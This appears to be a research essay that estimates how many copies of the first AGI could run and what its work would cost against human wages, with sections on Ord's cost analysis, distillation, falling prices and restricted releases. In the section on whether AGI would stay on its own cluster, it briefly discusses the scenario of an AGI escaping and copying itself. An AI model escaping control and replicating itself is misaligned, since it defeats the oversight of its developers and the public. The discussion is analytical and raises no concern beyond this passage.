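| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.1 billion | 11 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 95 million | 950,000 |

The longest contexts reduce the number of copies by a factor of 40, before any allowance for weaker tokens. An AGI that works by writing dozens of drafts, keeping long notes and reading them back would therefore need both more tokens and more compute for each one. The simple formula omits the extra compute per token if it uses two operations per parameter for every token. The world's capacity to run a model of this size is growing about 3.4 times a year, and at that rate it would take roughly three years to make up for the factor of 40.

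### Would AGI stay on its own cluster?

Steven Byrnes objected to the essay's starting point. He thought the chips used to train the first AGI would matter for a few months at most, and that the better question was how many copies could run on most of the world's computers.

He described several ways for AGI to spread. Someone might steal or leak the model, the AGI might escape and copy itself, or rivals might build their own. Even if none of this happened, a company whose AGI could do any remote job could earn revenue by running it on rented computers. It would outbid every other customer for cloud computing and use the profits to rent more, until it had most of what was available. If two companies had AGI, they would bid against each other, and the cloud company's chips would run AGIs whichever won.

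The essay's reply agreed that an estimate for the world's computers would be useful, but said the early period could last a substantial time. It argued that only a few companies are near the frontier, so including rivals would multiply the count only modestly. Long-term contracts would tie up some of the world's chips, and a system that was barely an AGI would be less able to escape than a superintelligent one. The reply also listed events that might hold AI at roughly human level for a while, such as a government pause or a collapse in chip production.

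Byrnes pointed out in response that a halt in training or chip production doesn't stop anyone from running an existing model on existing chips. A pause might even give thieves and rivals time to catch up.

Byrnes's argument about outbidding works much better for a cheap AGI than for an expensive one. At a cost ratio of 0.1, a dollar of computation does $10 worth of work, so the company can pay far more for chips than ordinary customers can. If the ratio is 10, the same dollar does only ten cents' worth of work. The company would then lose money on every job it took from a person, and would have no reason to rent the world's computers to do those jobs. It might still buy computation for research or for a few problems that no human expert could solve in time, but that is a much smaller market. The AGI would spread as he describes only after its costs had fallen.

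Theft of a very laborious AGI matters less at first for the same reason. A thief with a thousand chips could run a useful number of copies of an out-of-the-box AGI, but perhaps not even one copy of a very laborious one at a useful speed.

Running the first AGI on all the world's AI chips, rather than only OpenAI's, would multiply the number of copies by seven to ten. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Byrnes would also include consumer PCs, which would add more copies. But plausible values for capabilities per token span a factor of thousands, so whether the first AGI works out of the box affects the number of copies much more than whose chips it runs on.

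### What the counts mean for AI research

Frontier AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total when Epoch AI made its 2025 estimate, not all of them researchers. Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents would be twice that number. The chip-based estimate for 2030 is 50 times the number of employees if capabilities per token are 0.01, and about 5,000 times if they are 1.

By this comparison, even a rather laborious AGI would be enough to transform AI research if it arrived in 2030. The AIs on one company's chips would outnumber those 10,000 people unless capabilities per token were below about 0.0002. This would not hold if AGI arrived early, because OpenAI's 2026 spending and a cost ratio of 10 would give 7,600 human equivalents, fewer than the people already working at the frontier companies.

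The comparison makes an AGI that needs extra inference compute look more useful than it would be, because Greenblatt's calculation uses the company's entire computing budget. AI researchers also need chips to train models and test ideas. If half the budget went to experiments, 10,000 human equivalents would be left to plan them and study the results, and the company would have no chips left to serve its customers. If the AGI needed little inference compute, the company could run 49.5 million human equivalents. It could then add 100,000 researchers using about 0.2% of its chips and leave nearly all the rest for experiments.

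Doubling the number of researchers also wouldn't double the speed of research. Many would try the same ideas, and some experiments take months regardless of how many researchers there are. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 could make a noticeable difference, but going from 10 million to 20 million might make very little, because by then there wouldn't be enough chips for their experiments.

Companies will use AI in research before they have AGI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. By the time an expensive AGI arrives, cheaper systems will probably be writing most of the code and running most of the experiments. The best use of the AGI's few thousand copies may then be to decide which experiments are worth running.

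## What human-level work would cost

An employer deciding whether to use the first AGI will compare its running cost with what people charge for the same work. At the hospital, the quick system's report cost $2.50 and the laborious system's cost $2,500, while the analyst earned $500. Researchers disagree about whether AI has been getting more expensive relative to people.

### Above and below the wage

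Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that the price of the first human-level systems will determine how quickly they affect the world. Earlier trends suggested that these systems would cost much less than human labour, so profits could pay for more chips and more copies, as in Byrnes's scenario.

Suppose the developer charges half of what a person would. At a cost ratio of 0.05, each dollar of computation brings in $10. If the developer spends all of that on chips, it can run ten times as many copies in the next round and a hundred times as many in the one after. The growth would slow before long, because the developer's demand would push up the price of chips and its output would push down the price of the work. At a cost ratio of 0.5, each dollar of computation brings in only a dollar, so the number of copies doesn't grow. The cost may therefore have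 to be well below the wage for this growth to happen, especially if customers don't yet trust the system enough to pay much for it.

Ord points out that each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times. Two such increases could raise the ratio of its cost to a human's from 0.05 to 5. There might then be a period in which AGI exists but costs more than people do. Safety researchers could study it, and developers could demonstrate it to world leaders, before it transformed the economy. This advantage depends on the developer showing the system to others, since a company that kept it secret would have this period to itself.

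The wage is only a rough dividing line. Some buyers would pay more for AI than a person costs, for instance if the work is dangerous, secret or urgent. In a discussion with Ord, Ben West also questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Still, for most jobs employers can hire a person instead, so the wage limits what they will pay for AI.

### Ord's hourly costs

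In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how much it cost to achieve METR's rising time horizons. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, the newest systems become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

He defined a model's hourly cost as

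hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon.

The hourly cost is based on the hours a human would need for the task. If running a model on a task at its two-hour horizon costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however quickly the model finishes.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to answer the question, because METR keeps running models after they stop improving, sometimes for much longer than necessary. He instead used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money allowed per task, with both axes logarithmic. On this chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left.

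For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches its curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point of contact, which he called the *sweet spot*. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterward. He also marked a *saturation point*, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

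The best rate for a human software engineer on this chart is $120 an hour. The last column below shows Ord's figures divided by that rate.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost | Cost ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau | 0.003 and 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks | 0.11 and 1 |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks | 0.33 and 2.9 |

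By these figures, o3 cost almost three times as much as an engineer on tasks it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflected unsustainable spending, and that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind the trend.

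Ord called his result only "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), and he acknowledged several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers only a few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated any correlations. Some models gave no answer until their budget was almost gone, which makes it hard to tell where their plateaus begin. Most seriously, the prices for o3 and GPT-5 seemed to be estimates based on o1, an older model, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower.

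### The case that costs are not rising

A reply to Ord posted online in 2026 used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon, and divided the inference cost of each run by what a human would have cost. For current frontier models, the median ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour at the $120 hourly wage Ord used. The ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

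The two methods give different cost figures for GPT-5. In the reply's data, GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, about 1% or less of an engineer's pay for the same work. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

The budget on METR's chart is a ceiling on every task, and most successful runs cost far less. Raising the ceiling above $10 mainly lets GPT-5 finish some tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so these extra successes lengthen the 50% horizon from about 2 hours towards 3.5. Ord's method divides the price of a very long task by a much shorter horizon. For example, if a four-hour task costs $20, its true rate is $5 an hour, but dividing $20 by a horizon of 1.6 hours gives $12.50.

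A second source of error is that the ceiling has to cover the most expensive successes needed to reach the horizon, while a typical success costs much less. Overall, the reply estimates that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. This is a convincing objection to Ord's dollar figures. It also undermines his trend, because an error that varies so much between models could create a trend where none exists.

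The reply then tested whether progress depends on heavy spending. It separately estimated the chance that a model solves a task of a given length and the chance that a successful run costs less than some cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the model solves the task under the cap. If a model solves 60% of two-hour tasks and 90% of those successes are under the cap, the chance is 54%, so two-hour tasks are within its *affordable time horizon*.

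Affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap tested, from no limit to 1/32 of human cost. The tightest caps excluded some models, but enough recent ones met them for the trend to continue. Ord had suggested in February that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher inference spending, but higher spending relative to wages seems to have played little part for the models in this data.

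### How far to trust the 3%

The 3% figure comes only from successful runs. Among tasks of the same length, a model may succeed mostly on the ones that happen to be cheap. According to the reply, cost ratios fell as successful tasks got longer, probably because of this selection. Including failed runs barely changed the figures for most models but raised them for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive. At the 80% time horizon, where selection matters less, ratios were still well below 1.

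The prices are also estimates. METR's data gives only the total number of tokens per run, so the reply assumed that models read and wrote about equal numbers and averaged the input and output prices. A check against a few tasks with known costs suggested this was reasonable. Scaffolds differed between models, and the models may have trained on similar tasks, which would make them look cheaper than they are on new work. But nobody asked the models to save money, so a company that cared about cost might have paid less.

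These problems probably affect the level of the ratio more than its trend. But an employer comparing the cost of AI with a wage needs to know the level, and the ratio may be too low for most real jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from skilled people who were new to each task, much like freelancers or new hires. An employee who already knew the project would be faster. If that employee needed a quarter of the time, a ratio of 3% would become 12%.

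METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole. The reply also predates the models released in late 2026, so the 3% figure may no longer hold for the newest ones.

Ord commented on a draft of the reply. He had already said that his limited data could raise the question but not really answer it. On the evidence so far, the reply's argument about METR's tasks is stronger than Ord's.

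### Failures, checking and experiments

An employer also has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results. Suppose one attempt has a cost ratio of c and succeeds with probability p, and that checking it takes a share v of the time a person would need to do the work. If the employer repeats the task until an attempt passes, and the checks never err, the overall ratio is

(c + v) ÷ p.

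The table takes c = 0.03 and assumes that the checker earns the same wage as the worker.

| Checking time as a share of doing the work | Half of attempts succeed | One attempt in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 5.3 |

If a human check of each attempt costs 20% as much as having a person do the task, and half of the attempts succeed, checking makes up 87% of the cost of AI work. Free computation would lower the ratio of AI cost to human cost only from 0.46 to 0.40. AI labour is therefore likely to be cheapest where programs can do the checking.

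The formula assumes that retrying a failed task might work. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The employer might therefore do better to allow one attempt and give any failure to a person. With the same 20% checking cost and 50% success rate, the total would be 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.73 of the wage, a saving of about a quarter.

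Results on office work look much less favourable. The software company Arize describes AA-Briefcase, a set of long knowledge-work tasks written by people who do such work at Google, McKinsey and BCG, and published by Artificial Analysis in June 2026. The leading model at the time cost about $31 per task but got everything right on only 3% of tasks, which comes to roughly $1,000 per fully correct result.

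If such a task took the hospital analyst a day, at a cost of $500, the cost ratio would be 0.06 per attempt but about 2 per fully correct result, excluding the cost of checking. Requiring a fully correct result is a strict standard, because people make mistakes too and a mostly correct report can still be useful. But the example shows that an attempt can cost far less than finished work.

Research can also be expensive for reasons that token prices don't reflect. In July 2026, researchers reported tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 was more cost-effective than people up to a budget of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300.

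After about $10,000 of spending, the two models had made improvements of roughly 1.5% and 1%. People would have achieved these for $3,750 and $2,500, so the models cost about 2.7 and 4 times as much. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, and the researchers thought that their setup encouraged wasteful ones. The estimate of human costs is also very rough. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8 would lose its advantage after $120 of spending. If they needed $10,000, it would keep its advantage up to $14,400.

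According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If agents cost 3% as much as human labor at $120 an hour, $23,000 would buy the equivalent of about 800 days of human work. It is hard to believe that one researcher gets that much work from agents in a day. More likely, much of the money goes on duplicated or low-value attempts, or agents cost well over 3% as much as humans for this work.

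The time people spend working with a model is still part of the cost. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a reduction of 45%.

### What this implies for the first AGI

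The reply's findings might seem to suggest that the first AGI will be cheap. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, gives a general reason to expect this, arguing that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. Spending on agents solves many problems cheaply, but further spending soon solves few more.

He applies this to a company that wants the most value after costs, which should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of value. At that point, the percentage gain in value from spending 1% more equals spending divided by value. So if 1% more spending adds only 0.1% more value, the work must be worth ten times what the company spends on it.

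Cunningham's rule also applies to the saturation points on Ord's chart, where 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 0.1%. If the value of the work is the wages it replaces, running a model that far makes sense only when its hourly cost there is at most a tenth of the wage, or $12. Grok 4, at $13, is just above this limit, but GPT-5, at $120, and o3, at $350, are far above it. Even if Ord's figures were right, a company trying to save money would have stopped much earlier with those two models, though a tester looking for their greatest ability would have continued.

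If Cunningham's wall also exists just below human level, the first AGI will probably cost less than people, because spending more won't produce it any sooner. But a cost ratio of 3% means that developers could spend about 30 times as much per attempt before matching the wage, and few published tests spend that much. In AISI's cyber tests, a budget 20 times as large raised the best 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14, which suggests that the wall is not always close. If spending still helps on the hardest tasks, somebody willing to pay more than the wage could have an AGI before anyone can run one cheaply.

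The reply accepts this possibility. It treats any gains from heavier spending as additional to the trend at ordinary costs, and says the first human-level AI may cost more than human labour, with cheap versions following soon after. So the first AGI can be expensive even while AI remains cheap on the tasks it has mastered.

Cost ratios also cover only tasks that AI can already do, and the rest may be far more expensive. Suppose a system does 95% of a job, measured in human hours, at 3% of the human wage for those hours, and the last 5% at 100 times the wage. Doing the whole job with AI would cost about five times as much as hiring a person. But if the employer gave the last 5% to a person, the total would be about 8% of the original wage, plus the cost of checking.

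In that case, systems that do most of the work cheaply could cause most of the economic change before AGI arrives. If the first AGI were expensive, researchers would still have time to study the last few abilities before they became widespread, but the economy might already be changing fast.

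## How extra computation is trained back into the model, and how long the expensive stage lasts

If the first AGI costs more than a person, its own work may help make it cheaper. The laborious system at the hospital writes dozens of drafts and discards nearly all of them, but its final report is a good example of what a better model should write on the first try. A developer can collect many such reports and train a new model on them.

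Ord describes a repeated version of this, called *iterated distillation and amplification*. The developer amplifies a model by giving it extra inference compute, then distils the result by training a new model to give the same answers without the extra compute. The developer then repeats both steps with the new model. Each round starts from a better model, so the same amount of extra compute should produce better answers than in the round before. Thomas Anthony's team and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano independently came up with the idea in 2017.

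### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success of this method is AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Its training went as follows:

1. The program starts with a neural network that looks at a position and immediately gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's parameters are random at first, so its guesses are worthless.
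2. Two copies play 25,000 games against each other, using a search program to look ahead. Before each move, the search calls the network thousands of times, to pick out promising moves and judge the positions they lead to.
3. Further training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those the search arrived at, and its estimates of the winner closer to how the games actually ended.
4. The improved network goes back into the search, and the process repeats.

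After 36 hours the program surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Over 40 days of training it played 29 million games, which Ord estimates to be about 1,160 rounds. According to Ord's original essay for Forethought, progress stopped when the network stopped improving at predicting what the search would choose.

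| Player | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |

On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so the 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search means odds of about 200,000 to one.

Without search, the network answers immediately and still plays about as well as a human professional. Training gave it an ability that previously took thousands of calls per move. But the version with search was already superhuman after 36 hours of training, while the network alone was only at professional level after 40 days. So in Go, human-level play came first with extra inference compute and later out of the box.

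Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who won. Even a network that starts with random weights can learn from the result, since the final score is correct however bad the moves were.

### What developers do with language models

Ord's version for language models would start with a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train a new model to give the final answers without the reasoning. Developers use several related methods, but most keep the reasoning.

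Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes a model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to right answers. As in AlphaGo Zero, the model learns from the results of its own extra computation. However, it learns to produce the whole chain of reasoning, so it gets better at reasoning at length instead of learning to answer without it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs well. It adds that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps of reasoning into each token.

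A second method is to use an amplified model to write synthetic data for the next pre-training run. Ord points out that the web still holds about 30 times as much text as developers used to train GPT-4, so they probably lack good text rather than text in general. A reasoning model can write large numbers of proofs and programs, and the developer can test them and keep the best. Ord thinks this might work for essays too, if models edit them heavily and then grade them for originality, insight and accuracy.

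Developers also distil large models into small ones. Once a leading model can write good chains of reasoning, a smaller model can learn to imitate them. The smaller model still writes out its reasoning, but each token costs less.

Later training can also shorten the reasoning. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so part of the saving probably came from using a stronger model rather than from training the same one to be brief.

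A model's ordinary settings let it reason, so an AGI could be human-level out of the box even if it needed some reasoning to reach that level, whereas AlphaGo Zero's bare network chooses moves without any search.

### Has the loop stalled?

Ord wrote that the full loop might fail for language models because it could level off quickly, need a bigger model at every step, take too long, or require years of engineering. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. In the later version of his essay, he added that nobody had yet seen a company make it work for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

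The record of immediate answers mostly supports his view. If developers had repeatedly distilled long reasoning into immediate answers, the time horizon for those answers should have grown about as fast as the horizon with reasoning. Until GPT-5.5, the horizon for immediate answers doubled only about once a year, half as fast as the horizon for software tasks with reasoning. Epoch AI also notes that the growth for immediate answers doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning.

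GPT-6 Astra's jump from about 3 minutes to about 30 is the best evidence on the other side. It could mean OpenAI has found a way to distil reasoning, but a looped design that does more computation per token would explain it equally well. In that case the result would fit Ord's worry about bigger models, because the model would still be doing the extra computation, but within each token.

Size seems to limit how capable a small model can be. Epoch AI expects that a model below some number of parameters can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

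It is harder to tell whether the method works beyond mathematics and code. Epoch AI reports that much of the work on reinforcement learning since o3 has gone into other fields, but this doesn't show that the work succeeded. Prices give some indirect evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the overall rise in benchmark scores with the rise when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, progress was roughly half as fast at constant cost. The difference was much smaller on contest mathematics and software engineering. One explanation they suggest is that those two fields gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model.

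We would expect that pattern if the gains from extra computation are easiest to train into a model where programs can check the work. The hospital's recommendation, though, lacks even the answer key that GPQA Diamond has. To run the loop on recommendations, a developer would need a model to grade them, and training on those grades could strengthen models' bias towards their own output. An AGI may therefore need little extra computation to write proofs and programs well before the same is true of its recommendations.

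### How fast the price falls

Distillation is only one reason AI gets cheaper. Developers also find better algorithms for running models, chips improve, and competition cuts into profits. Estimates of the combined effect differ enormously.

Epoch AI's early figures showed the steepest price declines. The price per token of a model that could match a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch AI has since said that these figures aren't ideal evidence, because price per token doesn't account for reasoning models using many more tokens. It also said that the figures are probably vulnerable to models having trained on the test questions.

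The newer estimates account for both the price of tokens and the number each model used. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the factor at 13 per year, based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

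Both studies found that prices fall fastest at the frontier. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Diminishing returns to inference compute would also shorten the period of high prices. Suppose a model gains only five points for each tenfold increase in computation, and its successor scores ten points higher at every budget. The successor can then match the old model's best score with a hundredth of the computation. If the old model had gained ten points per tenfold increase, the successor would need a tenth. So an AGI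 that reaches human level at a point where extra computation barely helps should get cheaper unusually fast.

The cautious estimates come from economists' price indices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of a token from a model of fixed quality falls by 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and found that prices fell only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a range of roughly 10% to 59%. Prices didn't fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task.

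Zhu's result doesn't refute Roodman and Bye's, since an index of this kind follows list prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach one score. Zhu's figures for completed tasks also rely on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu says they can't test the 13-fold estimate. Roodman and Bye's measure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the cheapest system able to write its report.

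However, Zhu gives a good reason to distrust all estimates based on benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models may have trained on the questions. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated fall in prices much slower under two of the three methods. The price of real work is probably falling more slowly than 13-fold a year.

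Prices may also be lower than the cost of the computation, because investors have been covering large losses at AI companies. Gundlach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them. After accounting for hardware, which improved about 1.3 times a year, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for GPQA Diamond, 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

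Prices also fall in steps. Both price indices show that companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, and that nearly all the improvement comes from new models. Half of the total change in Zhu's index happened in two months, February and September 2025. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. The first AGI's level of performance might therefore stay expensive for months and then become affordable the day its successor comes out.

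### How long the expensive stage lasts

A simple formula turns these rates into a length of time. If the first AGI has a cost ratio of R, and the cost of its level of performance falls F times a year, the ratio after t years is R ÷ F^t. The cost reaches the human wage when this equals 1, so

length of the expensive stage in years = ln R ÷ ln F.

The hospital's laborious report costs five times the analyst's pay. If that cost fell by a factor of 13 each year, it would match the analyst's pay after about seven and a half months.

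| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Starting at 10 times human cost | Starting at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | List prices across the market | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 3.2 times | Better algorithms alone | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| 5 times | Low estimate for a fixed benchmark score | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| 9 times | Slowest fall in Epoch AI's early data | 13 months | 2.1 years |
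| 13 times | Roodman and Bye's average | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 20 times | Greenblatt's example | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 75 times | A new level of performance, at first | 6 months | 1.1 years |

The length of the expensive stage grows less than proportionally with the starting cost. If an AGI starts at 100 times human cost, its cost takes only twice as long to fall to the human wage as it would from ten times.

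The 75-fold annual rate doesn't last, so the durations in the bottom row are too short. If the rate slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, as in Roodman and Bye's data, the expensive stage lasts about 7 months when the starting cost is ten times a human's and about 16 months when it is 100 times.

The second row shows roughly what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped. Better algorithms alone would take about two years to bring an AGI's cost down from ten times the wage to the wage. The interval of 1.54 to 6.75 times a year gives a range of 14 months to more than five years.

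Greenblatt's 20-fold rate comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, which came out a year and a half later and which he thought was about as capable and roughly 100 times cheaper. He admitted he had picked a striking case. Yet when a commenter asked how long AGI would stay scarce and expensive, he said three months or less was plausible.

Greenblatt's guess of three months is much shorter than his own figures imply. To fall from ten times human cost to the human wage in that time, the price would have to drop 10,000-fold a year. Even if it dropped 75-fold a year, three months would be long enough only if the AGI started at less than three times human cost. Greenblatt expected AI to be speeding up AI research a great deal by then, and he also expected unusually fast savings where the first AGI had used inference compute inefficiently. Both expectations are reasonable, but together they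 would have to make prices fall far faster than anyone has measured over a whole market. Nine months to a year and a half seems a better guess for an AGI that starts at ten times human cost.

Even that may be too short for an employer, who also pays for failed attempts and checking. For this reason, one reader of Roodman and Bye's post expected the full price to fall much more slowly. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and checking each one costs 20% of the human wage. The employer breaks even only when an attempt costs 30% of the wage, since (0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 1. If the price per attempt falls 13-fold a year, an AGI that starts at ten times the wage takes 16 months to reach that level, compared with 11 months to match the wage itself.

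A developer that runs the AGI for its own research pays the cost of the computation rather than the market price. If it has no competitor, it could keep the price high for customers after its own costs have fallen. The expensive stage would then last longer for customers than for the developer.

### What the old price buys by then

Greenblatt's point about "smarter" AIs matters more than the exact number of months. If the cost of producing a report with AI has fallen from ten times a human's wage to the same as the wage, the old budget buys ten times the computation the better model needs for that report, which may be enough for work well above human level.

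In an extreme example, AlphaGo Zero's network could play like a professional without any search by the end of its training, and with search it was more than 2,000 points stronger than any human. Language models may not follow this pattern, because extra computation may add little above human level where nobody can check the answers. But developers have so far tended to spend their savings on better performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of reaching any given score was falling, the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

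If that continues, the months when human-level AI is scarce and expensive will be followed immediately by a period when stronger AI is. Safety researchers would have had those months to study the first system, but the most capable one would be new to them.

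## Who would get the system first

If the first AGI were cheap to run, its developer could offer it to everyone on the day of release, but if it were expensive, the developer could run only a few copies and would have to choose who got them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Ord contrasted human-level work at 10 cents an hour with the same work at $10,000 an hour, which would spread only as fast as its price fell.

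If AGI were expensive to run, each user could have very little of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has around a billion users, and serving them took about half of its computation in 2025. The same share of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computation in 2026 would be $25 billion. At $3,000 an hour, Greenblatt's figure for work at ten times a top expert's pay, this would buy about 8.3 million hours, or 30 seconds a year for each user. If the work cost a hundredth of the expert's pay, each user could have about eight hours a year. So even a fairly cheap AGI would need usage limits, at least until paying customers had funded more chips.

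The developer would look for uses worth more than $3,000 an hour rather than hand out expert work 30 seconds at a time. Its own research is the obvious one, because a single good idea can make every later model cheaper. Governments could outbid the public or demand access. Only customers with very valuable problems would get the remaining capacity.

A developer might also hold back a cheap system because it thinks the system is dangerous. Danger and cost were both factors in Anthropic's 2026 releases, so those releases are a useful but imperfect test case.

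### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to organisations that would use it to secure important software. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them, so ability to pay probably mattered little at this stage.

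| Model | Released | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Glasswing partners | $25, $125 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | A small number of Glasswing partners | $10, $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Customers generally | $10, $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Late 2026 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8, $40 |

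Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was safety. It wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Attackers could use this ability as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

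Anthropic also appears to be short of compute. In a draft blog post that it published by accident, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to become much more efficient before any general release, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, described outages and usage caps at peak hours that April. OpenAI's revenue chief accused Anthropic in a memo of failing to secure enough compute, though OpenAI is a competitor and has an interest in making that claim.

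The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives security as one reason. Officials also reportedly feared that the extra users would leave too little computation for the government's own use. The National Security Agency already had access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

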